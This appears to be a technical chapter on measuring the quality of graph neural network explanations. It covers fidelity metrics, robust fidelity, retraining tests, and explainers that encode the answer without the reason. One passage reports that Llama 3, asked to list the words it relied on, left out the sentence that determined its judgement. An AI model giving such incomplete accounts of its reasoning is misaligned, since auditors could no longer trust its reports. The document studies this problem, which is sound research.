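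Rudin's argument applies to integrated gradients as much as to PGExplainer, since both leave the target model unchanged. The paradox that Li and colleagues see in XGNN concerns only the explainer. XGNN explains a class instead of a single prediction. It uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that builds a graph one edge at a time, so that the target model assigns the graph to the class with high probability. If the generator produces a ring of carbon atoms for "mutagenic", a chemist can't tell why from its weights.

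But the chemist may not need to know how the explainer chose the ring, because some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing how the factors were found. Similarly, running the target model once on the ring shows what probability the model assigns it. For an explanation subgraph, running the model on two altered graphs and comparing the results with the original prediction gives Fid− and Fid+. This calculation doesn't use the explainer's weights, so it works the same way whether PGExplainer, a chemist or a random draw selected the subgraph.

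This is a good reply to the two-black-boxes objection, but not to Rudin's, because a black box still makes the decision. Re-running the model is also a weaker check than multiplying factors to see whether they are right, because it shows only what the target model outputs for the altered graph. To draw a conclusion about the original prediction, a user has to assume that the model responds to the selected part in the same way when the rest of the graph is missing.

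### PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX

Two explainers avoid the objection by doing without a trained neural network. PGM-Explainer, which Vu and Thai (2020) introduced in *PGM-Explainer*, produces an explanation that is itself a small, readable model. For a prediction about a whole graph, it works as follows:

1. It picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and records whether the target model's prediction changes significantly. It does this many times.
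2. It runs statistical tests on the records and drops the nodes whose disturbance appears unrelated to the prediction.
3. It searches for the Bayesian network that best fits the remaining records, with a penalty for complexity.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. For example, Vu and Thai use such a network to explain the role that a GNN predicts for a node E in a planted motif. In their network, the probability of that role is 47.2% when nothing is known about E's neighbours, and 65.8% once the state of a neighbour, A, is known.

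Unlike a mask, such a table can show that either group is enough for the prediction in the molecule with two redundant groups. When each group is disturbed with probability 0.5, the table's entries show that the prediction changes only if both are disturbed.

Vu and Thai prove that the variables they keep contain all the statistical information about the prediction, assuming that some Bayesian network matches every independence in the data exactly. That assumption can fail. Suppose the prediction changes when exactly one of two groups is disturbed, but not when both are. If each group is disturbed with probability 0.5, knowing whether one was disturbed leaves the chance of a change at 50%. The tests look at two variables at a time, so they would drop both groups.

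SubgraphX makes its search open instead of its output. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, start from the whole graph and remove one node at a time, always keeping the rest connected, until the subgraph is small enough. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many such sequences and chooses each step by the highest value of

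Q + λ × R × √(visits to all steps from here) / (1 + visits to this step).

Q is the average final score of the sequences that took this step, R is the score of the subgraph right after it, and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, R = 0.5 and nine visits in total, an untried step gets a bonus of 1.5, while one with five visits gets 0.25. The search therefore tries new steps before it settles on the best ones.

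The score is a Shapley value like those in the molecule tests, but it averages the effect of adding the whole candidate subgraph instead of a single atom. In the example with two redundant groups, one group adds 1 when the other is absent and 0 when the other is present, so it scores 0.5. A candidate that contains both groups scores 1. SubgraphX therefore ranks the candidate with both groups higher, whereas a mask with a size penalty keeps only one group. But SubgraphX's candidates must be connected, so a candidate with both groups must also include the atoms between them, which may put it over the size limit.

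Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. With nitrobenzene's NO2 group as the candidate, the other 11 atoms form 2¹¹ = 2,048 sets. SubgraphX counts only atoms within range of the GNN's layers, which for a three-layer GNN leaves seven atoms and 128 sets. It then estimates the average from a sample of these sets. Li and colleagues point out that the search tree still grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

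Both methods re-run the model on altered inputs, so a reader can follow every step and still not know whether the model's answers mean anything. In nitrobenzene, for example, PGM-Explainer would replace an atom's features with the average of all 14 atoms, which is 43% carbon, 36% hydrogen, 14% oxygen and 7% nitrogen. SubgraphX scores its candidates by running the target model on parts of molecules.

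### When a correct explanation fails

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being toxic because it contains a toxic group, and an explainer correctly selects that group. Given the group alone, the GNN outputs 0.2. Fid− is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the correct explanation scores badly.

This can happen because the group alone is an out-of-distribution graph, one unlike those the GNN was trained on. Those were whole molecules, so training did not constrain the GNN's output for three atoms on their own. But a Fid− of 0.7 could also mean that the explainer chose the wrong group, or that the GNN needs the group together with the ring that holds it. Fid− can't distinguish these three cases. Fid+ is ambiguous too, because removing the group may lower the probability simply by leaving a damaged molecule.

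*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) constructs an extreme case in which a classifier outputs yes if a graph contains a certain ring and has enough edges overall. Nearly all the graphs in the data have enough edges, so the ring usually determines the output. The ring alone has too few edges, so the classifier outputs no for it and the ring gets the worst possible Fid−. The score correctly reflects that this classifier needs more than the ring, but it is wrong about what distinguishes the two classes of graphs.

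Trained GNNs behave similarly. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, examined the whole-graph vectors computed by a GIN trained on MUTAG. Fragments that make molecules toxic lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones, and the GIN classified these fragments as non-toxic. The distances were compared in two-dimensional projections, which can distort them, but the wrong predictions don't depend on the projection.

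Amara and colleagues also ranked explainers by faithfulness, their name for a score based on Fid−, and included three artificial baselines. "Truth" marks the planted or expert answer, "Inverse" marks everything else, and "Random" marks edges at random. Inverse scored far higher than any other method on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and Random scored highest on BA-2motifs. Either the GNNs relied on the wrong edges or the test mismeasured which edges they relied on, and we can't tell which from the score.

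The results can also depend on how edges are removed. On five of six datasets, Amara and colleagues got a different top three when they deleted edges than when they set the edges' weights to 0. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to build one ranking of edges based on deleting them and another based on silencing their messages, then scored both rankings under each kind of removal. For GNNs that rescale messages by the number of neighbours or by attention, the gap between the rankings depended on the scoring method in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of those, each ranking did better under the kind of removal that had produced it. Di Mauro and colleagues don't call either kind correct, and recommend reporting which one a test uses.

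### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues found cases where out-of-distribution effects reverse the order in which ordinary fidelity ranks explainers. These effects can therefore matter even when fidelity is used only to compare explainers, as in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which applies the same Fid+ and Fid− procedure to every method. One defence of this use is that the effects matter less in comparisons, which would be true if they lowered all scores about equally.

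For one graph from each of two datasets, they compared the true motif with a subgraph that was chosen to mislead the test and lacks the information that determines the label. On BA-2motifs, Fid−, where lower is better, was −0.036 for the motif and −0.052 for the wrong subgraph, a slightly better score for the wrong one. The gap was much larger on MUTAG, at 0.627 for the motif and −0.030 for the wrong subgraph. Fid+, where higher is better, was also better for the wrong subgraph on MUTAG, at 0.697 compared with 0.619 for the motif. Because both graphs were hand-picked, these results show that a wrong subgraph can score better than the true motif, but not how often this happens.

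An explainer that searches for high fidelity could favour such subgraphs. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, combine both directions of fidelity into one score between 0 and 1 and use it in a tree search like SubgraphX's. Their method reached higher fidelity than SubgraphX on MUTAG at every size they tried. But in the MUTAG case above, their formula would give the true motif 0.48 and the wrong subgraph 0.82. Higher fidelity is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation when the search has optimised fidelity.

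The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose is to change less of the graph at a time. Let E(α, H) be a random sample that includes each edge of H with probability α. Their revised measures are:

- robust Fid+ = p(G) − average of p(G without E(α₁, explanation))
- robust Fid− = p(G) − average of p(explanation together with E(α₂, rest of the graph))

They set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, and average over 50 samples. The first measure removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges, and the second keeps the whole explanation and removes about a tenth of the other edges. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the formulas give ordinary fidelity. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the measures remove no edges, so every explanation scores 0.

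Both revised measures ranked the true motif first in the two cases. On MUTAG, robust Fid+ was 0.092 for the motif and 0.056 for the wrong subgraph, and robust Fid− was 0.303 and 0.352, respectively. The margins are much smaller than those by which ordinary fidelity ranked them wrongly.

For a broader test, Zheng and colleagues gradually altered the true motifs by removing up to 90% of their edges and adding edges from elsewhere. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edges that differed from the true motif. Ideally, Fid+ falls as that number grows, giving a correlation of −1, and Fid− rises, giving a correlation of 1.

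| GNN and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
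| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The revised measures track the damage almost perfectly in seven of the eight rows. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, where the motif is a 3-by-3 grid, they rank the selections in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN may generalise poorly on this task, but its test accuracy was 97%, higher than the GCN's 94%. Perhaps the GIN doesn't rely on the grid as they assume, in which case the error could be in the planted answer rather than the measures.

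The same doubt applies to the whole table, because matching the planted motifs is evidence that an explainer is right only if the GNNs use those motifs. Zheng and colleagues infer this from the GNNs' accuracy, which was only 81% to 82% on the MUTAG test molecules.

Small changes also bring back a weakness of gradients. Suppose each of the two redundant groups in the example is a single edge. Selecting both gives the best possible explanation, and its ordinary Fid+ is 1. If robust Fid+ removes each selected edge with probability 0.1, both disappear in only 1% of samples, so the score is 0.01, barely above the 0 of an irrelevant edge. Removing more edges would separate the two scores, but it would also produce stranger graphs. On Tree-Cycles, robust Fid+ already ranked selections in the wrong order once α₁ went above 0.2. On real data without a known motif, users can't check where the ranking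 fails, so they can't use that to choose α₁.

The revised measures took about 4 to 17 times as long to compute. They still give a perfect robust Fid− score to an explanation that keeps the whole graph, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Retraining on what is left

GInX-Eval takes the opposite approach and makes the damaged graphs familiar to the model. Amara and colleagues first collect an explainer's output for every graph in the training and test sets. They remove the top 10% of edges from each graph, continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeat this with larger shares, up to 90%. The score at a share t is

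GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top t of edges.

A high score means that the removed edges contained information the model could not recover from the rest. A second score, EdgeRank, multiplies the increase in GInX at each step by 1 − t and adds up the results, so early losses count for more. A fall in accuracy of 35 percentage points contributes 0.35 if it happens in the first step, but only 0.175 if it happens as the share of edges removed goes from 50% to 60%.

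The artificial baselines show why retraining matters. Amara and colleagues used graphs that contain either a house or a grid, and removed edges in the Inverse order, which leaves this motif until last. Without retraining, accuracy fell even while the motif was intact, so damage to the rest of the graph caused the drop. With retraining, accuracy stayed level in the Inverse order but fell sharply in the Truth order after the first 10% of edges were removed.

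They then tested 12 explainers on six datasets. In most cases, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and PGExplainer did no better than random edges. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did about as well as Random and Truth. This contradicts the link prediction and molecule tests, where gradient methods beat GNNExplainer.

The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because on every dataset but one, Random also lowered accuracy about as much as Truth. If the correct answer scores no better than chance, we can learn little about a method from its failure to beat chance. Amara and colleagues attribute this result partly to correlations among edges. Removing a few edges of a motif can make the others useless, and random removal takes a few edges from most motifs.

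Correlated features can also make a good explanation look bad. Suppose a GNN recognises toxic molecules by an NO2 group, and nearly all of these molecules also contain a chlorine atom. An explainer that selects NO2 is right. But when the group is removed and the GNN is retrained, it learns to use chlorine instead, its accuracy hardly changes, and the explanation looks uninformative. GInX-Eval measures what a retrained model needs, which may differ from what the original model used. If the explainer removes different edges for each class, the retrained model can even learn to identify the class from which edges are missing.

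GInX-Eval also can't assess a single explanation, because it needs explanations for a whole dataset. Testing 12 explainers at nine levels takes 108 rounds of training for each dataset and GNN. Amara and colleagues recommend it for validating other measures and planted answers, not for routine use.

### Explanations as a guide for new models

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test explanations by using them to train new models. If an explanation identifies what causes a molecule's property, a GNN that focuses on that part should do well on unfamiliar molecules too. For example, they might train the GNN on the lightest quarter of the molecules and test it on the heavier ones. The out-of-distribution graphs in this test are whole molecules, not fragments.

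They first reduce an explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and mark every node that matches this pattern as important. A new GNN then learns the task with a penalty on the gradients of all unmarked nodes, which discourages it from using them. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which this GNN beats an ordinary one on the shifted data:

EGS = (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without × 100%.

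An improvement from 0.70 to 0.735, for instance, gives an EGS of 5%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on four datasets, with four types of GNN and eight explainers. When a GAT received the planted or expert explanation as guidance, the EGS ranged from 0.01% to 10.58% in the main results. On MUTAG, most explainers scored above zero but well below the expert explanation.

The positive scores are less impressive because each reported score is the highest of three, one from each of the other quarters of the data. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. With a GIN, even expert explanations scored below zero on two splits of one molecular dataset.

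Reducing explanations to a common pattern can also remove the explainer's influence on the score. On graphs with planted triangles, the pattern often shrank to a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. Every node then counted as important, so there was nothing to penalize, and many explainers scored exactly 0. These zeros don't show whether the explainers had found the triangles.

EGS also measures something different from fidelity. Suppose a target model relies on a quirk of its training data, such as a solvent molecule that happens to accompany the toxic samples. A faithful explanation points to the solvent and should get a low EGS, because the solvent is poor guidance for a new model, while an unfaithful explanation that points to the true cause should get a high one. EGS therefore suits a chemist who wants to learn about toxicity, but it would mislead an auditor looking for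 the target model's mistakes.

None of these proposals has replaced ordinary fidelity. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) still reports it, but warns that a low score may reflect the model's poor performance on altered graphs. The paper's main measure is agreement with human annotations, which tests plausibility.

### Enough for the output, or used by the model

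If the target model gives the same output for a selection as for the full graph, the selection is enough to produce that output. This holds however the explainer found the selection, even if the selection is an out-of-distribution graph. But the model may not have used the selection when it processed the full graph.

Two small networks show why no number of further runs can close this gap. Let a and b be 1 if a molecule contains group A or group B, and 0 otherwise:

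- first network: output = a + (1 − a) × b
- second network: output = b + (1 − b) × a

When both groups are present, the first network gets its output of 1 entirely from group A, because it multiplies B's contribution by 0, while the second gets it entirely from B. But both formulas equal a + b − ab, so the networks give the same output for every input, including fractional weights. Fidelity, Shapley values, gradients and masks are therefore identical for the two networks, and only their intermediate values differ.

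Checking both Fid− and Fid+ can at least give a warning of such cases, as with the two redundant groups. Suppose an explainer selects a chain of rapid transfers as the reason a bank's GNN flags an account as fraudulent. If the GNN flags the account both when given only the chain and when the chain is removed, something else in the graph is also enough for the flag. An auditor would want to know if that was, for example, the account's links to customers in one district. An auditor who looked only at Fid− would conclude that the transfers explain the decision.

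## How a trained explainer can pass on the answer without the reason

A selection of edges can reproduce the target model's output without containing the reason for that output. A trained explainer may compute the answer from the full graph and then select edges that indicate it, regardless of what those edges contain. Researchers call this encoding.

Suppose every molecule in a dataset has one ring of five, six or seven carbon atoms with an OH group attached, and the class is the size of the ring. Two networks train together. The selector sees the whole molecule and selects bonds. The predictor sees only these bonds and the atoms at their ends, and has to name the class. Training could produce this code:

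| Ring size | Selected bond |
|---|---|
| Five | Carbon–hydrogen |
| Six | Carbon–oxygen |
| Seven | Oxygen–hydrogen |

Every molecule contains all three kinds of bond, so none of these bonds is evidence about ring size. The predictor is still right every time because it has learned which kind of bond the explainer selects for each class. If each selected bond carries a penalty, this code scores better than an explanation that shows the ring, which would need five to seven bonds.

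PGExplainer and GraphMask leave the target model unchanged, so the model can't learn to read such a code. The clearest evidence of encoding comes from methods for images and tables that train both the explainer and the predictor.

### Ten digits from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined two such methods, L2X and INVASE, which date from 2018 and 2019. INVASE trains its selector and predictor to maximise the average of

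log q(y | selected features) − λ × (number of selected features),

where y is the correct class and q is the probability that the predictor gives it. L2X leaves out the penalty and fixes the number of features in advance.

On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly when limited to one pixel per image. A network given all 784 pixels reached 97.8%. The selector can convey the digit through the pixel's position by choosing a different position for each digit, since the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits this well.

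The predictor can detect the positions of the selected features because hidden features look different from visible ones. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that if hidden features carry a marker that never occurs as a real value, the masked input reveals exactly which features the selector chose. The predictor then receives both the values of the selected features and the information that the selector chose only those.

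### Why one feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues prove that L2X's result is no accident. Their first lemma has three conditions: the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with every selected feature. The best solution for jointly trained networks then selects at most one feature per input. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The selector sees the full input, so it can work out the class.
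2. It has to tell the predictor which of K classes this is, which takes log₂ K bits. For ten digits, that is 3.3 bits.
3. There are D ways to select one of D features, so if D is at least K, each class can have its own feature. One of 784 pixels can convey 9.6 bits.
4. The predictor learns which feature stands for which class and predicts as well as it could from the full input. Selecting more features cannot improve the prediction, but it increases the penalty.

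Another lemma covers labels that the input doesn't fully determine. The selector then has to convey the probability of each label, using a different selection for each set of probabilities. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, so even two pixels can convey the probabilities in fine detail.

The lemmas describe the optimal solution, which training may not reach. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. BASE-X, a jointly trained method they built for comparison, selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, and an empty selection can also encode a class.

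### Features that decide which others matter

Joint training can also leave out a feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call this a control flow feature. In their example, a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood value that indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is most informative about the risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to select the right image without selecting troponin itself. The predictor can then distinguish the two cases by the kind of image it receives.

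A second lemma gives this result for any outcome that follows a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. The proof compares a selector that keeps every feature along the branch with one that keeps only those at its end. Both allow equally good predictions, since the features at the end identify the branch, but the second incurs a smaller penalty because it keeps fewer features.

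This failure is harder to notice than the digit code because the selected features are informative. A doctor shown a heart scan as the explanation would see nothing odd, and would not learn that a blood test made the scan relevant.

To measure the problem, Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic datasets with 11 features, in which the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas produces the label. The eleventh feature therefore matters for every example, but according to the lemma, the best solution never selects it. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. The researchers attribute INVASE's selection of the feature to incomplete training, while L2X may have had room for an extra feature within its limit.

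### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is a predictor that never learns from the selector's choices. EVAL-X applies this idea to testing explanations:

1. It takes a training example and hides each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the feature's value.
2. It trains an evaluator network to predict the label from the remaining features.
3. After training, it runs the evaluator on the explainer's selections and measures the accuracy.

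Features are hidden at random, regardless of the label, so the evaluator can learn to predict the label only from the visible values. A perfectly trained evaluator would output the true probability of each label given those values.

REAL-X applies the same idea to training an explainer. It alternates between two updates:

1. It hides features at random and adjusts the predictor to name the correct label.
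2. It runs the predictor on the selector's choices and adjusts only the selector, to raise the probability of the correct label and select fewer features.

The table's first column gives each method's accuracy on MNIST with its own predictor, and the second gives EVAL-X's accuracy on the same selections.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
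| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X, so the gap between them comes mainly from how the predictor learns. REAL-X also selected the eleventh feature for every example in the synthetic datasets, but it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did (2.6% to 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1%).

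EVAL-X's estimates are less certain for very small selections. Its training hides each of the 784 pixels with probability 0.5, which leaves about 392 visible and almost never fewer than 340. EVAL-X therefore had practically no training on single pixels, and its 11.4% for L2X is an extrapolation, though a believable one. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the synthetic data by training 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of the 11 features. EVAL-X's AUC was at most 0.027 lower than that of the separate models. The same check is not feasible for 784 pixels because there are too many subsets.

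Jethani and colleagues then used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. Given L2X's selections, its own predictor diagnosed 75.0% of the test images correctly, while EVAL-X diagnosed 54.0% correctly. For BASE-X the figures were 74.3% and 51.7%. Both methods' selections were therefore hardly better than chance once the code no longer helped. They report that REAL-X did better when evaluated with EVAL-X.

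Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether their selections showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart, which is where a radiologist would look. The ranks are strong evidence that its explanations are plausible. They can't show what a particular network relied on, and the experiment had no fixed target model to explain, because all four methods learned to predict the X-rays' labels.

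### Retraining can learn the code

A test that retrains a model on the selected features lacks EVAL-X's protection. The new model gets the same selections in training and in testing, so it can learn the code as the original predictor did. A model retrained on L2X's single pixels would probably score about 96% again, since L2X's own predictor was trained on exactly these inputs.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses one such test, DiffROAR, which trains one model on the highest-ranked input features and another on the lowest-ranked, then takes the difference in their accuracy. DiffROAR could give L2X a high score for encoding the answer in its choice of features. The risk is probably smaller for the gradients DiffROAR was designed to test, because they are not trained to produce a ranking that a predictor can decode.

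GInX-Eval and ROAR, the image test on which DiffROAR builds, retrain on what is left after removing the selection. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows that this fails in a different way, using an example that amounts to three fair coins, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label matches a if c is heads and b if c is tails. An explainer selects a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never selects c. The two remaining coins don't help predict the label, so ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score even though it leaves out c, which determined the selection.

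### A formal definition

Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing two probabilities. Let v be a set of features. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(label | values of v, and the explainer selected v) ≠ P(label | values of v).

In the coin example, suppose a is heads. Given only this value, the probability that the label is heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If we also know that the explainer selected a, we can infer that c is heads too, and the probability rises to 0.9. In the ring example, if the three classes are equally common, seeing a carbon–oxygen bond leaves the probability of a six-atom ring at 1/3. Knowing that the selector chose this bond raises it to 1.

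An explainer that always selects the same features cannot encode the answer in its selection, because the selection is the same whatever the answer is. More generally, an explanation that does not encode the answer this way contains every informative input that affected the selection. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

The definition also exposes a gap in EVAL-X. They score a selection by the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives the label, so values closer to 0 are better. For the coins, a perfect evaluator gives:

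| Selected coins | Encodes? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | No | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b it points to, without c | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode gets the best score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds. But if the explanation may contain only one coin, the explanation in the first row is not allowed, and the encoding explanation scores highest. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

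REAL-X optimises nearly the same score, so a tight limit on how much it can select should lead it to encode as well. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments. In the first, which used simulated data with a control feature, REAL-X could select only one feature, and on at least 80% of the inputs it selected the one the control feature pointed to. In the second, the colour of one image patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X could select only one patch, and every time it selected the relevant picture and left out the coloured patch.

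Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is 20 times the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the selected values. In the coin example, this information is 0.10, so the encoding explanation's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5, well below the others. In practice, STRIPE-X has to estimate the information with another trained classifier, and Puli and colleagues warn that estimation errors can lead to wrong scores.

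Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, had already shown how to fool EVAL-X deliberately. They took a model's prediction for a movie review and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that prediction in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, compared with the model's 92.5% on full reviews. They count only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the method went undetected. Someone with access to EVAL-X would need only one word from the review, as long as EVAL-X makes the same prediction from that word.

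EVAL-X tests whether the selected values predict a label, not whether the model used them. Words typical of bad reviews are real evidence that a review is bad, so their good score is justified. But the explanation was based only on the model's predicted label, so it can't show which words the model relied on.

### From pixels to edges

The first lemma applies most directly to graph models that train a selector and a predictor together. Even in these models, counting edges overstates how many classes a one-edge code can convey. A pixel can be identified by its fixed position in an image, but a GNN gives the same output however the nodes are numbered, so it can recognise an edge only by its features and surroundings. Cyclohexanol, a six-carbon ring with an OH group, has 19 bonds. If the predictor sees only one bond and the elements at its ends, it can distinguish just four kinds: carbon–carbon,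 carbon–hydrogen, carbon–oxygen and oxygen–hydrogen. Selecting no bond gives a fifth possible message, so the code can still convey three classes.

In BA-2motifs, nodes have no informative features, so any single edge looks the same to the predictor as any other. To encode the class, an explainer would have to vary the size or shape of its selection, for example by selecting one edge for a house and two for a ring. The lemma should therefore refer to selections that the predictor can distinguish, rather than to features.

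The fourth step of the proof also fails for PGExplainer and GraphMask. Their predictor is the target model, which was trained on whole graphs and then frozen. All the molecules it trained on had a carbon–oxygen bond, and nothing taught it that this bond alone means a six-atom ring. The lemma therefore does not guarantee that these explainers will encode the answer.

*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) treats L2X, INVASE and REAL-X as versions of one statistical model, with a selector, a predictor, a rule for filling in removed features and a limit on size. It similarly distinguishes methods that train the predictor from those in which a fixed predictor has to reproduce the output it gives on the full input. PGExplainer and GraphMask resemble the latter.

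### How a frozen model can still respond to a code

When the target model is frozen, an explainer can encode the answer in its selection only if it has access to the answer and some selections already lead the model to give that answer.

PGExplainer's MLP takes the target model's final node vectors as input, so it has access to the model's answer for a single node and possibly for a whole graph. GraphMask's gates receive less information, but those in the upper layers may also receive enough to determine the answer. This follows from the design of the two methods and doesn't show that the trained networks use the answer when they select edges.

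The second requirement depends on the target model. Suppose a frozen GNN gives the following probabilities when it receives a single bond. The numbers are invented.

| Bond on its own | Five-atom ring | Six-atom ring | Seven-atom ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon–hydrogen | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Carbon–oxygen | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Oxygen–hydrogen | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Single bonds are unlike the graphs this GNN was trained on, so its training did not determine these outputs, but the explainer can learn to exploit them. It can reproduce the answer for five-atom rings by keeping a carbon–hydrogen bond, and for six-atom rings by keeping the carbon–oxygen bond. No single bond works for seven-atom rings, so the explainer would have to keep more of the molecule, perhaps including the ring itself. Freezing the GNN therefore limits which codes the explainer can use but does not prevent it from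 using one.

GraphMask also leaves part of the prediction process trainable. The target model is frozen, but in every explained run it receives trained baseline messages in place of the blocked ones. In principle, training could produce a baseline that makes the model's output depend on how many messages the gates block.

Parts of this argument have experimental support. Zheng and colleagues hand-picked a MUTAG subgraph that lacked the motif but scored better than it, which shows that a trained GNN can respond strongly to a wrong selection. Puli and colleagues' experiments with REAL-X show that a selector can encode predictions even when the predictor is never trained on the selector's choices. However, REAL-X's predictor was trained on partial inputs, and most target GNNs are not. The encoding experiments by Jethani and colleagues and by Puli and colleagues used tables, images and text,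 so they do not establish whether PGExplainer or GraphMask encodes predictions on real graphs, or how often.

Puli and colleagues also showed that encoding doesn't require an explainer trained for the task. In 2024, they gave the language model Llama 3 short texts that described a day with one adjective and a movie with another. Some texts ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the movie and list all the words it relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

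### Information in the weights

Soft masks can carry an answer even if the explainer selects the same edge for every class. In the toy network, a weight w on nitromethane's carbon–nitrogen bond gives the carbon atom a last entry of 2w after two layers. Suppose a frozen classifier reads this entry and outputs class A below 0.8, class B from 0.8 to 1.4, and class C above 1.4:

| Weight of the bond | Last entry | Output |
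|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | C |

An explainer that has the answer can produce any of the three outputs by adjusting this one weight. All three explanations look identical to a user who sees only the top-ranked bond. The code also works in graphs without features, where a GNN couldn't distinguish one edge from another.

This goes beyond the "introduced evidence" that Yuan and colleagues describe, because here the weight varies systematically with the class. GraphMask scores each edge by the probability that its gate is not exactly 0, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that these scores ended up close to 0 or 1. PGExplainer has less protection because many of its weights are still fractional at the end of training.

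Running the target model on the final subgraph, with every kept edge at full strength, removes any information carried by the fractional weights. But the explainer can still encode the answer in its choice of which edges to keep. L2X's code lay in what it selected, as did the code in the ring example, where every bond was either present or absent.

### Checking a graph explainer for encoding

Senetaire and colleagues try to prevent encoding by changing how the removed features are filled in. Instead of using a constant such as 0, they sample several sets of plausible values given the selected features and average the predictions. The predictor's inputs are then complete, and the selector's choice is hard to detect from them. They report more plausible selections with this method. For a molecule, it would mean sampling plausible molecules around the selected bonds, which requires a good generative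 model.

EVAL-X could also be adapted to a frozen GNN. Jethani et al. and Puli et al. both point out that the labels can come from a model instead of the data. The evaluator would then learn from random subgraphs, with the GNN's predictions on the full graphs as labels. It would estimate how much a selection reveals about the GNN's answer, but it would also be another trained network whose errors nobody has measured.

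For small explanation subgraphs, Puli and colleagues' definition suggests a check that needs no extra network. Suppose PGExplainer keeps a lone carbon–oxygen bond whenever the GNN predicts a six-atom ring. A user can count how many of the molecules with a different predicted ring size also contain this bond. If all of them do, the bond's presence can't distinguish six-atom rings, and the explainer's choice to keep it is conveying the answer. A low Fid+ score should be a second warning, because removing the bond leaves the ring intact. The count is less useful for large subgraphs, which may occur in only one molecule, leaving nothing to compare.

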